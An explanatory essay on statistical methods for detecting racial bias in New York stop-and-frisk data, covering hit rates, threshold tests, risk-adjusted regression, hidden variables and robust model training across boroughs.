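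This could happen in several ways. Officers in one precinct may tick "suspicious clothing" for any heavy coat, while officers elsewhere tick it only for a heavy coat in July. Or officers in both places may use the box the same way, but such clothing may have little to do with weapons in one of the neighbourhoods.

Individual weights are weak evidence, though, because the most extreme of the model's thousands of weights will include some flukes. The list also contains large negative weights for Mondays in precinct 49 and for August in precinct 114, which are hard to explain by what a tick means. Goel and colleagues warn against reading statistical significance into the weights, because the fitting method can bias them. A better test is whether a model predicts worse when it ignores location.

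### A scoring rule with local thresholds

Their simplified rule provides such a test. They fitted a smaller model with only the precinct, the type of location and 18 of the circumstances that officers tick, and did not allow any tick to lower the predicted chance of a weapon. Thirteen of the 18 circumstances got zero weight, including "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Rounding the other five weights to whole numbers left only three above zero.

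| Circumstance | Points | Weight before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 3 | 2.6 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 1 | 0.8 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 | 0.6 |
| Witness report | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ongoing investigation | 0 | 0.1 |

An officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if they reach the local threshold:

points ≥ T − β − γ

T is a single number for the whole city and determines how many stops the rule allows. β and γ are the weights for the precinct and the type of location. They are higher where officers find weapons more often in stops with the same boxes ticked, so the threshold is lower there. If the threshold is 2, a suspicious object is enough by itself, but a bulge is not. In many areas, particularly in lower Manhattan, the threshold is zero, so officers would make the same stops as before. The rule only screens people whom an officer would otherwise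 have stopped, because the data contain nobody else.

With local thresholds, the rule recovers half of the weapons from 8% of the stops, compared with 6% for the full model. When Goel and colleagues removed the precinct and the type of location and applied one threshold everywhere, the rule performed considerably worse.

The comparison also suggests that most of the value of knowing the location, for finding weapons, comes from differences in base rates. The simple rule gives a suspicious object three points in every precinct and varies only the threshold, so it corrects for different base rates but not for differences in how strongly a ticked box predicts a weapon. The full model can capture both, and it also uses age, time of day and many other variables, but it reduces the share of stops needed to find half the weapons by only two percentage points.

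The thresholds tend to be highest in precincts with a lot of crime, many stops and mostly Black and Hispanic residents. One might expect the opposite, since a suspicious object could be more worrying where there is more violence. Goel and colleagues suggest that the listed circumstances may be poorer signs of a weapon in those neighbourhoods, or that officers there may be quicker to call an object suspicious.

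This difference affects how long the model stays usable. If the neighbourhood makes the signs less informative, the thresholds should still hold when the officers change, but if the cause is officers' habits, new training or a new commander could make the thresholds wrong within months. Police practice did change. In the last four months of 2013, officers made 88% fewer weapon stops than in the same months of 2012, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Some of that rise may come from a change in where the stops took place, but officers probably also became more selective within each area. Goel and colleagues say such a rule would probably need periodic updating.

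### What officers saw, and what the stops were for

One objection is that officers may have relied on things the form does not capture, so some stops with a low predicted chance of a weapon may have been better justified than they look. Goel and colleagues reply that the model includes hundreds of variables and that the department designed the form to record what it considers important. They add that the law requires officers to be able to state their reasons, so a reason they cannot state is a poor defence of a stop.

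The legal reply is stronger than the statistical one, since a ticked box records little of what the officer actually saw. But unrecorded information can justify only a limited share of the stops that a model rates as unlikely to find a weapon. If a calibrated model gives a group of stops an average chance of 1%, at most a fifth of them could really have had a chance of 5% or more, because otherwise the group would have produced more weapons than it did. Unrecorded information could still distort the comparison between races, because officers may have had better evidence of this kind for one race than for another.

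Another objection is that officers may have used stops to show their presence, discourage people from carrying weapons or gather information, rather than to find weapons. Goel and colleagues answer that the officers gave suspected weapon possession as the reason, and that an effective search can still be illegal. The benefit is also uncertain. *Does it Matter Where?* (Chanin, Gibbons and Appleyard, 2024) reviews some studies in which intensive use of stops went along with lower crime and others that found little or no effect. Still, if deterrence was the real aim in high-crime areas, that would help explain why hit rates were so low there.

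### Studies that found little or no bias

The police department asked the research organization RAND to examine its 2006 stops. RAND's report, Greg Ridgeway's *Analysis of Racial Disparities* (2007), found that most of the racial differences shrank after adjustment for time, place and the reason for the stop. Before adjustment, officers were 70% more likely to find a weapon when they frisked a white person than when they frisked a Black person. Among people in similar circumstances, they found eight weapons per 1,000 frisks of white people and seven per 1,000 frisks of Black people, a difference that could easily be chance. They still found contraband of all kinds more often on white people (6.4%) than on Black people (5.7%).

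These figures differ less from those of Goel and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions do. In both, accounting for circumstances removes most of the raw gap. The remaining gap is larger in the later study, which covers different years and includes only stops for suspected weapon possession.

RAND also compared individual officers with colleagues who made stops at the same times and places. Of the 2,756 officers it could assess, it flagged five for stopping many more Black people than their colleagues did and ten for stopping many more Hispanic people. It could not assess another 15,855 officers, who made 46% of the stops, mostly because they had each made too few. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) describes the statistical method, which aims to avoid flagging officers by mistake. The method can find unusual officers, but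 it cannot detect a bias that everyone in a precinct shares.

The measured disparity in stop decisions depended on the baseline. Police stopped Black people 50% more often than their share of the population would predict, about as often as their share of arrests would, and 20% to 30% less often than their share of suspect descriptions would. RAND considered every such baseline questionable. In *Rand Report Glosses Over Racial Disparities in NYPD’s Stop-and-Frisk Practices*, the New York Civil Liberties Union's director objected that no analysis changed the number of law-abiding people police had stopped. That objection concerns the burden of the policy, and explaining the burden by location would not justify it.

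Coviello and Persico (2013), in *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*, used 2.6 million stops of Black and white people from 2003 to 2011. They argue that an unbiased officer who wants to make arrests would stop people of each race until further stops were equally likely to lead to an arrest. By this test, officers are stopping too many Black people if those stops are less likely to lead to an arrest than stops of white people. They compare arrest rates within precincts because pooling precincts with different rates could create a false racial gap, as in the earlier example of two areas.

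The table shows the rate for Black people minus the rate for white people, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last row combines arrests (weighted 0.82) and summonses (weighted 0.18).

| Result of the stop | Without precinct | With precinct |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | −0.36 (0.47) | +0.39 (0.20) |
| Summons | +0.13 (0.38) | −1.79 (0.32) |
| Weighted combination | −0.27 (0.38) | 0.00 (0.17) |

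Adjusting for precinct reversed the sign for arrests, and Coviello and Persico concluded that officers were not biased against Black people. But neither arrest figure, adjusted or unadjusted, is statistically significant at the 5% level. The summons result is much stronger statistically, and it suggests bias against Black people. Coviello and Persico argue that officers care more about arrests, and that the test shows no bias against Black people as long as an arrest is worth more than about four summonses. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on how much officers value an arrest relative to a summons, which nobody has measured.

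Arrest figures can also hide bias. If officers stop Black people on weaker evidence but arrest them more readily, the two biases can cancel out. Coviello and Persico found no significant racial difference in arrests among people stopped for the same type of crime, but such a cancellation would produce that result too. Goel and colleagues report similar results when they used arrests in weapon stops, so the choice of outcome alone probably does not explain why the two studies disagree. *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities*, the 2015 journal version of Coviello and Persico's paper, again found no average bias against Black people in the decision to stop, but "suggestive evidence" of bias in the decision to frisk.

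Commanders could send too many officers to Black neighbourhoods even if those officers treated everyone in a precinct alike. Precincts with larger Black populations had more stops per resident (a correlation of 0.39). Coviello and Persico argue that this correlation cannot settle whether the deployment was biased, because that would require knowing how much crime each additional officer prevents in each precinct. Adjusting for precinct removes the effects of deployment from the comparison, whether or not the deployment was fair.

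### Differences within a precinct

Precincts are large, and policing can vary a good deal within one. From 2003, the department's Operation Impact sent large numbers of officers to small "Impact Zones". *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) notes that these zones were in mostly minority neighbourhoods and had much higher stop rates than the surrounding areas. It adjusts for whether each stop took place in a zone. The city has never published official digital boundaries for the zones, so the best available source is a set of small maps from an earlier study. The stop records give coordinates but don't show whether a stop was in a zone, so the zone is a hidden variable for anyone who has only those records.

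The department still concentrates some units in particular places. Lane (2026), in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*, reports that one of these units, the Neighborhood Safety Teams, was set up in 2022 to look for illegal guns in high-crime neighbourhoods. In 2025, 91% of the people stopped by the specialized units were Black or Hispanic. A model given the precinct but not the unit would group these stops with those of ordinary patrol officers answering calls.

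Evidence from San Jose, California, suggests that citywide models can miss local patterns. Chanin and colleagues analysed 22,363 pedestrian stops there, first with a multilevel model that assumed the same relationships across the whole city. In that model, the location of a stop did not predict whether officers searched or formally interviewed the person. Location did matter when they used geographically weighted regression, which estimates a separate relationship around each stop and gives nearby stops more weight. Officers were more likely to search and interview Black and Hispanic people in some areas with high concentrations of white or minority residents. The method is exploratory, and with thousands of local estimates some patterns will arise by chance. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) also allows for local differences in New York by estimating a separate distribution of risk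 for each race in each precinct.

The link between stops and neighbourhoods also appears outside the United States. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025), a study of stop and search in London, cites research that links economic inequality and large minority populations to the places where police use the power.

Census figures describe who lives in a precinct, which may differ from who is on its streets. In *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024) used anonymous mobile phone data to estimate how much time residents of each New York precinct spend in the others. In an invented example, 10% of a precinct's residents are Black, but Black people make up 30% of those present once visitors are counted. If 30% of the people stopped there are Black, stops of Black people are three times what their share of residents would predict, but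 match their share of the people present.

Using the phone records with the actual data from 2003 to 2013 changed the estimates substantially but did not remove the racial gap. Huang and colleagues found a large racial bias in the use of force, counting the decision to stop someone as part of the process. They also found that police treated Black people differently in mostly white precincts. Gelman and colleagues had seen signs of this in records from the 1990s. Officers stopped Black people at a high rate in the mostly white 19th Precinct, and white people at a high rate in several Bronx precincts, where many of them had probably come to buy drugs.

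## Can a hidden variable be told apart from discrimination?

Officers may frisk Black people more often because of bias, or because of something relevant that the stop form leaves out. Controlling for more variables does not always help, since an unfair practice may work through a variable such as neighbourhood. Telling the explanations apart requires assumptions about the evidence officers had and a judgement about which reasons for a frisk are legitimate.

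### Too few controls, or too many

Suppose police stop 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people in two areas. In area A they stop 800 Black and 200 white people, and in area B they stop 200 Black and 800 white people. Officers frisk 70% of the people they stop in A and 40% in B, whatever the person's race. Across both areas they frisk 64% of Black people and 46% of white people, a gap of 18 percentage points, but there is no gap within either area.

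Which result is misleading depends on why officers frisk more in A. If people stopped there are much more likely to have a weapon and officers are responding to that, the 18-point gap is an example of omitted-variable bias. The analysis leaves out a legitimate reason for frisking, and race appears to matter because it is correlated with that reason. But if weapons are equally rare in both areas, controlling for area hides an unjustified practice that falls mainly on Black people. The law professor Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias. The frisk counts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which one is true.

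Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, discuss Ayres's main example, the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Controlling for diplomas in a regression would have hidden the requirement's effect on Black employees.

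The paper's appendix, *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrates this with a small model. For an employee with a diploma, the chance of promotion rises from 0 to 1 with experience, and an employee without one has no chance. If 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, and experience is spread evenly in both groups, the company promotes 15% of Black and 35% of white employees. Controlling for experience alone leaves the 20-point gap, while also controlling for diplomas reduces it to zero.

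Location can work in the same way. An earlier version of the paper, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2019), gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even if lenders had chosen those neighbourhoods because of race.

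US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an official acts with a discriminatory purpose, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect on a group, whatever the purpose. The court in *Floyd* considered disparate treatment. Federal disparate-impact law applies only in certain fields, such as employment and housing, so measuring a disparate impact in police frisks does not by itself establish a legal violation.

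### Frisk rates at equal risk

Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which counts each recorded fact only as far as it predicts what the decision is meant to be about. For a frisk, that is whether the person has a weapon, since the law allows frisks only for officers' safety.

They applied the method to 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. The first step was to estimate each person's risk, meaning the chance that he or she was carrying a weapon. They trained a model on the people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, using everything on the form that an officer could have known before the frisk, including race and place. They then used it to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not, and fitted a simple regression to the frisk decisions in those two years:

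P(frisk) = β(race) + β(risk) · R

R is the estimated risk, and β(race) is a separate constant for each racial group. The risk-adjusted gap is the constant for Black or Hispanic people minus the constant for white people. Location has no term of its own, so it can affect the gap only by changing R. In the two-area example, the gap would stay at 18 points if weapons were equally common in both areas. It would fall to zero if the difference in risk fully accounted for the difference in frisk rates.

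Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The 2019 version compares these rates as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of being frisked were 1.33 for Black people and 0.79 for white people, an odds ratio of about 1.7. The 2026 version uses percentage points. The figures below compare Black or Hispanic people with white people.

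| Adjusted for | Odds ratio, Black (2019) | Odds ratio, Hispanic (2019) | Gap in points, both groups (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 | 13 to 14 |
| Every recorded control | about 1.2 | about 1.2 | 3 to 4 |
| Risk | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 15 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 | – |

Adjusting for risk slightly widens the raw gap because stopped white people were more likely to have a weapon. Their average estimated risk was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. The adjustment is small because officers hardly responded to risk. Judging from the rounded figures, an extra percentage point of risk raised the chance of a frisk by only one or two points. Officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time.

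Controlling for everything shrinks the gap because the controls include circumstances such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but predict weapons poorly. This adjustment can be a correction or a distortion, depending on the question. An analyst has some reason to control for furtive movements when asking whether officers treated people differently because of their race. If the question is whether the frisks were justified, the movements matter only to the extent that they predict weapons.

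A risk-adjusted gap is weak evidence that officers took race into account. For the 2019 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues simulated officers whose frisk decisions depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race. The risk-adjusted odds ratios were still 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. These are not far below the ratios in the real records, so much of the real gap could come from officers relying on poor signs of a weapon.

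One can also argue for controlling for location as well as risk. Commanders might want more frisks in high-crime neighbourhoods to deter people from carrying weapons, or officers might have more time for frisks where more of them are on patrol. Controlling for the precinct and the type of location lowered the odds ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black people at about 2.0. If one thinks deterrence doesn't justify frisking a person who is unlikely to be armed, 1.9 is the relevant figure for Hispanic people.

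### How strong would a hidden variable have to be?

The risk estimates could be wrong because officers see things that the form does not record. Suppose people who give suspicious answers are more likely to carry a weapon and more likely to be frisked. Then, among people whose forms look identical, those who were frisked would be more likely to have a weapon than those who were not. A model trained only on frisked people would overestimate the risk of everyone else.

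The 2019 version represents this with an unmeasured yes-or-no variable, u, following a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. It has three parameters:

- q is the share of people for whom u is "yes". It can differ by race.
- α is the amount by which a "yes" raises the logarithm of the odds of a frisk.
- δ is the amount by which a "yes" raises the logarithm of the odds that a frisk would find a weapon.

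An analyst cannot learn these values from the records, but can calculate the rest after assuming them. Suppose officers frisk half of the people with a certain set of recorded features, and find weapons on 2% of those they frisk. Suppose also that half of all the people with these features gave suspicious answers, and that such answers triple both the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon. Officers must then have frisked 63% of the people who gave suspicious answers and 37% of the others. The chance of having a weapon must have been about 2.6% for those who gave suspicious answers and 0.9% for the rest. The people whom officers did not frisk then had an average risk of 1.5%, but the model would have estimated 2%.

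This kind of error could exaggerate the racial gap. Officers did not frisk 56% of the white people they stopped, a larger share than in the other groups, so the model might overstate white people's risk the most.

Jung and colleagues let α and δ range from 0 to log 3, so that a "yes" could multiply each of the odds by up to three, and let q take any value from 0 to 1 for each race. They recomputed the gap over a grid of these values and recorded the smallest and largest results. Even at the smallest gap, Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk, with or without the adjustment for location.

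The 2026 version replaces the three parameters with one number, ε, the average absolute difference between estimated and true risk. According to the supporting information, methods with many parameters are hard to calibrate credibly, and others require assumptions about the form the confounding takes. An algorithm finds the smallest and largest gaps possible if the true risks differ from the estimates by at most ε on average and the average risk of frisked people in each racial group still fits the data.

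To choose a plausible ε, Jung and colleagues deleted the 20 tick-boxes that describe the circumstances of a stop and re-estimated everyone's risk. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is large when only 1.7% of frisks find a weapon. With an error of that size, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points for both groups. Large gaps remained even with an error of about 0.85 points, half the rate at which frisks find weapons. They don't report the error at which the gap would disappear, so we know only that a hidden variable would have to distort the risk estimates by more than about 0.85 points to remove it.

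A test of 0.7 points may not be severe, because what an officer saw and heard could be more informative than all 20 boxes together.

The result is also less certain within neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues divided the precincts into three groups by the share of stopped people who were not white, and found broadly similar gaps in each. But in the group where that share was at least 97%, an error of 0.7 points could reverse the direction of the gap or hide one about ten times as large as the estimate. Police stopped so few white people there that there is little data for the comparison.

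### Why hit rates can mislead

Comparing hit rates seems to avoid the problem of unrecorded evidence. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if officers require the same evidence for everyone, searches of each group should succeed equally often, even if nobody else knows what the evidence was. Goel and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they estimated hit rates for "similarly situated" white people.

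Inferring discrimination from hit rates can fail, as Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) show in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*. In their example, officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying a weapon. White people have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black people have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time for white people and 50% of the time for Black people. The difference suggests bias against Black people, although officers applied the same rule to everyone.

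Hit rates can also be equal when officers are biased. Suppose officers search Black people who have at least a 5% chance of carrying contraband, but search white people only if the chance is at least 10%. If half of the Black people have a 5% chance and half have a 75% chance, officers search them all and find contraband 40% of the time. If white people have either a 1% or a 40% chance, officers search only those with a 40% chance, so they also find contraband 40% of the time.

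Both examples illustrate infra-marginality. Bias concerns the threshold, the least evidence on which an officer will act, but a hit rate is an average over everyone above it, including people far above. Coviello and Persico's comparison of arrest rates also infers something about marginal stops from average ones. That inference is valid if everyone in a group is equally likely to carry contraband. John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd built a model in 2001 in which this condition holds, but Gaebler and Goel (2025) note in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that critics have found the model's key assumption at odds with the evidence.

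Gaebler and Goel propose looking at search rates and hit rates together. If officers search one group more often and find contraband on it less often, they are probably applying a lower threshold to that group. This is certain if the group's share of the people at each level of risk, meaning the chance of carrying contraband, only rises or only falls as risk increases. The example from Pierson and colleagues breaks this condition because everyone at 50% risk is Black and everyone at 75% is white. If more Black people than white people were in the higher-risk category, the combined test would indicate bias that did not exist.

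Real distributions of risk are probably less extreme. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bail, police stops and law school admissions. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people.

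New York's citywide figures fit the pattern this test is meant to detect. Officers frisked Black people more often than white people, and in RAND's unadjusted figures for 2006, they found weapons on Black people less often. But both differences could also appear citywide if officers frisked everyone in mostly Black precincts on less suspicion, while treating Black and white people within each precinct the same.

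### Estimating the thresholds

A threshold test tries to estimate the thresholds themselves. Camelia Simoiu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and Pierson and colleagues made it much faster and applied it to New York. The model assumes that an officer who stops someone sees the person's chance of carrying a weapon, p, and frisks the person if p is above a threshold t, which depends on race and precinct. For each race in each precinct, that gives two equations:

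frisk rate = P(p > t)

hit rate = E[p | p > t]

The second expression is the average of p among people above the threshold. If officers lower the threshold for a group, they frisk more of its members, and a smaller share of those frisks find a weapon. If instead the group contains more people who are very likely to be armed, the frisk rate and the hit rate can both rise. Comparing the two rates can therefore help show which is happening.

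Two observed rates for each racial group in a precinct cannot determine both a threshold and a whole distribution of risk. Pierson and colleagues assume a family of distributions with only two parameters, roughly the share of people who carry weapons and how easily officers can distinguish them from everyone else. The model builds each parameter from one term for race and one for precinct. With three racial groups and 75 precincts, there are 450 observed rates and 381 unknowns (225 thresholds and 156 terms for race and precinct), so the rates can determine the unknowns.

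The assumption about race and precinct is strong. It means the difference in risk between Black and white people who are stopped follows the same pattern everywhere, apart from a general shift for each precinct. If the true pattern varies, the model may record the variation as a difference in thresholds. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates are sensitive to the model's form and that the data alone do not identify them.

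Pierson and colleagues analyzed 2.7 million stops from 2008 to 2012 and estimated consistently lower frisk thresholds for Black and Hispanic people than for white people in the same precinct. The thresholds were still lower when the researchers split the data by year, time of day, age or sex. As a placebo test, they replaced race with the day of the week and, as hoped, found little difference in thresholds.

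Unrecorded evidence about whether a person is armed does not invalidate this test, because it is part of the distribution of p. A hidden variable that changes the threshold is a bigger problem. Pierson and colleagues give the example of officers who frisk more readily at night, when more of the people they stop are Black. They could check time of day because it is on the form, but they could not check every such variable. Another obvious candidate is whether the stop took place in an Impact Zone. If officers used a lower threshold for everyone inside a zone, and the people stopped there were mostly Black, the difference between thresholds inside and outside the zone would appear as a difference between races in a model with one threshold per race in each precinct.

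Pierson and colleagues also adapted the test to the decision to stop someone, using about 723,000 stops for suspected weapon possession. The records omit people whom officers did not stop, so the test takes the racial make-up of each precinct from the census and assumes that officers are equally likely to meet any resident. To check this assumption, they tried white shares from half to twice the census figure. The thresholds stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white people, 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic people, and 0.8% and 1.2% for Black people. This suggests that errors in the population figures matter little, but the check does not test the assumed shape of the risk distribution.

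### Stops before and after dark

The veil-of-darkness test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006, relies on officers finding it harder to see a person's race in the dark. It compares stops made at the same time of day in daylight and in darkness. At 6 pm, for example, New York is light in June and dark in December. If Black people make up a smaller share of stops when it is dark, that suggests officers use race when they can see it.

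*The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, by Jun Yuan and Xinyue Ye, combines this comparison with a threshold test. From 723,553 weapon stops, they kept the 146,491 that took place at times of day that are light for part of the year and dark for the rest, leaving out the ambiguous minutes between sunset and dusk. When they ran the ordinary threshold test separately on the daylight and darkness stops, it produced very different distributions of risk. The logic of the veil of darkness requires the distributions to be the same, so their model uses a single distribution for both. It also requires every threshold to be lower in darkness:

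t(darkness) = t(daylight) − decay, where decay ≥ 0

In simulations with 50 precincts, the new test had higher recall for biased precincts than the ordinary one, but its estimates of the thresholds were less accurate. Yuan and Ye suggest that the ordinary test had overfitted. This is unconvincing because they measured error against the true thresholds, and overfitting would normally increase that error. They also generated the data with one distribution of risk and with thresholds that fall at night, so the simulations show that the method can work when its assumptions are true.

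On the New York data, the new test again found lower thresholds for minorities. But the model requires thresholds to fall after dark, so its estimates are not evidence that they do. This requirement also fits poorly with the idea behind the test. Suppose that by day officers stop white people at a 6% chance of a weapon and Black people at 1%. If officers could not see race at all after dark, they would have to use one threshold for everyone, probably somewhere in between. The threshold for Black people would then rise, which the model does not allow.

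Yuan and Ye justify the rule with an invalid proof that lower thresholds at night must also be closer together. Thresholds of 50% and 60% by day could fall to 25% and 54% at night, which would widen the difference from 10 points to 29.

Yuan and Ye's results by precinct also suggest that something besides visibility changes after dark. The estimated bias fell substantially at night in some brightly lit precincts, where officers can still see well, and changed little in some of the darkest ones. Yuan and Ye attribute this to changes in police practice. The season could also explain it, because comparing light and dark evenings at the same hour mostly means comparing summer with winter. People wear heavier clothes in winter, and different people may be out on the street. If so, the differences in distribution that the ordinary test found may have been partly real.

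### Giving the hidden variable a name

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues analyse data on men whom New York police stopped in 2014. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person been of another race, with everything that race influences changed to match. Checking this requires a causal graph. In theirs, events such as a frisk, a search, the use of force or an arrest have two causes, race and an unobserved factor labelled "criminality", which they assume is independent of race. They offer the model as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

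The graph leaves out location, although the paper uses the coordinates of the stops to draw maps. Any effect of location therefore appears in the model as an effect of race or criminality. Suppose officers arrest 15% of the people they stop in area A and 5% in area B, whatever their race, and that the stops divide between the areas as in the earlier example. Officers then arrest 13% of the Black people they stop and 7% of the white people. The model would estimate that a stopped white man's chance of arrest would rise from 7% to 13% if he were Black, although race makes no difference within either area.

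That answer may be right. If segregation means that a person's race affects where police stop him, location is a mediator, and the six points are part of the total effect of race. But if the question is whether officers would have treated a man of another race differently on the same street, the correct answer is zero. A graph without location cannot separate the two effects.

The criminality factor would also reflect location. Among people of the same race, those stopped in A are more likely to be arrested. If officers there also frisk, search and use force more often, these events will tend to occur together, and the model will account for this correlation by assigning higher criminality to people stopped in A. A prediction based on this factor would be counterfactually fair according to the model, but it would tend to rate a man as more criminal because police had stopped him in A.

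## Can a model trained mostly in Manhattan be made to work in Brooklyn?

A model trained mostly on Manhattan's stops can do slightly better in Brooklyn if its training takes account of where each stop took place. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on New York's stop records to predict whether a stop would end in an arrest. The models' inputs were 27 observations that officers report (26, according to the paper's appendix) and did not include the location. Between 10% and 60% of the training stops came from Brooklyn and the rest from Manhattan, while every test stop was in Brooklyn. Using the true boroughs during training raised accuracy by just under 4 percentage points. Using guesses from paid online workers instead raised it by 1.5 points, to 62%.

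### Which worst case to prepare for

If 80% of the training stops are in Manhattan, a model trained in the ordinary way mostly learns Manhattan's patterns. Robust training instead minimises the error on the worst of a set of possible distributions, which in this method are subgroups that make up at least a share α of the training data. If α is 20%, the model has to do reasonably well on every permitted fifth of the stops, which could include one entirely in Brooklyn. The result depends on which subgroups the researcher permits.

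In the earlier two-area example, 200 of the 1,000 ticked stops were in area A, with a hit rate of 10%, and 800 were in area B, with a hit rate of 2%. Suppose α is 10%, so a subgroup must contain at least 200 of the 2,000 stops. The table shows how far the hit rate could vary in a subgroup of 200 ticked stops.

| What may define the subgroup | Lowest hit rate | Highest hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outcome (x, y) | 0% | 18% |
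| Inputs only (x) | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Inputs and area (x, c) | 2% | 10% |

Guarding against every possible subgroup is too pessimistic. If the outcome can define a subgroup, one subgroup contains 200 ticked stops with no weapons and another contains all 36 weapons found in ticked stops, and neither resembles a real place. When each prediction is either right or wrong, the worst subgroup is a collection of the model's mistakes. A model that is wrong on 25% of stops and a model that is wrong on 40% are each wrong on every stop in some fifth of the data, so the worst case doesn't show which model is better.

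Robust training that guards only against shifts in x does not address the problem, because it relies on the covariate-shift assumption. It treats the 3.6% hit rate for ticked stops as fixed, but that rate changes between areas. If the assumption holds, the best possible predictor for the training data is also the best for every permitted subgroup, so robust training can help only when the model is too simple to match that predictor.

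Guarding against shifts in x and c together lies between the two. The hit rate for ticked stops can then range only from B's 2% to A's 10%. This range is right if the inputs and the area together account for the whole shift, the condition that Srivastava and colleagues express through d-separation.

### The cut-off and the smoothing

Srivastava and colleagues call their method UV-DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization over unmeasured variables. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a stop, a number that is larger for worse predictions, and let r(x,c) be the average loss among stops with the same inputs and the same value of the hidden variable. Training looks for the model with the smallest worst-case loss, R:

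R = min over η of { (1/α) · E[max(r(x,c) − η, 0)] + η }

E stands for the average over the training data, and η is a cut-off. Only losses above the cut-off add to the average, so training concentrates on the kinds of stop that the model predicts worst. Suppose five equally common kinds of stop have average losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and α is 20%. With η at 0.4, only the last kind exceeds the cut-off, by 0.5, so R is (1/0.2) × (0.2 × 0.5) + 0.4 = 0.9, which is the average loss of the worst fifth.

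The trouble is that r(x,c) is an average over stops that are identical in x and c, and many combinations of tick-boxes and hidden variables occur only once. Replacing the average with each stop's own loss would bring the outcome back in, and the method would again guard against every possible subgroup. Srivastava and colleagues therefore assume that similar stops have similar average losses. For n training stops, they minimise an upper bound on R:

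(1/α) · √[(1/n) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − Σⱼ(Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η, 0)²] + (L/n) Σᵢⱼ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖) Bᵢⱼ + η

Each Bᵢⱼ is an amount of loss moved from stop i to stop j. Moving it incurs a penalty that rises with the distance between the two stops and with L. If one stop has a high loss but its close neighbours have low ones, its loss can be spread among them with little penalty, so that stop has little influence. If a whole cluster of similar stops has high losses, moving those losses elsewhere incurs a large penalty, so training has to improve the predictions for that cluster.

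This estimate approaches its true value as the number of stops, n, grows, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. In d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). With 26 inputs, even ignoring the dimensions of c, halving the error at this rate would take 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as many stops. The method may do much better in practice, but only experiments can show how well it does with a few thousand stops.

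### Why the guesses must use the outcome

The finished model takes only x as input. The method uses the hidden variable only during training, to help determine which stops count as similar. It can draw values for that variable at random from p(c|x,y), its distribution given the inputs and the outcome, so it doesn't need the true value for each stop.

In the two-area example, 20 of the 36 ticked stops that found a weapon were in A (56%), compared with 180 of the 964 that found nothing (19%). If someone randomly labels stops "A" or "B" using the proportion for each outcome, many labels will be wrong, but the ticked stops labelled A will still have a hit rate of about 10%, and those labelled B about 2%, as in reality. If the person ignores the outcome and labels a random 20% of all ticked stops "A", both groups will have a hit rate of about 3.6%.

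For the same reason, guessing c when the model is in use does not help. The outcome is still unknown then, so the guess can only be based on x, and it adds no information beyond x.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated patients in the earlier pregnancy example, in which some patients lie about their symptoms. The chance of lying ranged from 5% to 80% in the training data and was 80% in the test data. When truthfulness was drawn using the outcome, UV-DRO relied more on the clinical measurement than ordinary training did and had lower test error across a wide range of lying rates in the training data. Robustness did not improve when truthfulness was drawn without the outcome. The simulation was a favourable case because it had only one hidden variable and the researchers knew its exact distribution.

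### Crowdworkers' reasons as a substitute

In most real problems, nobody knows p(c|x,y). Srivastava and colleagues approximated it by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at each training case and its outcome and write down what else might explain the outcome. The workers answered in their own words, so the researchers did not have to list the possible hidden variables in advance.

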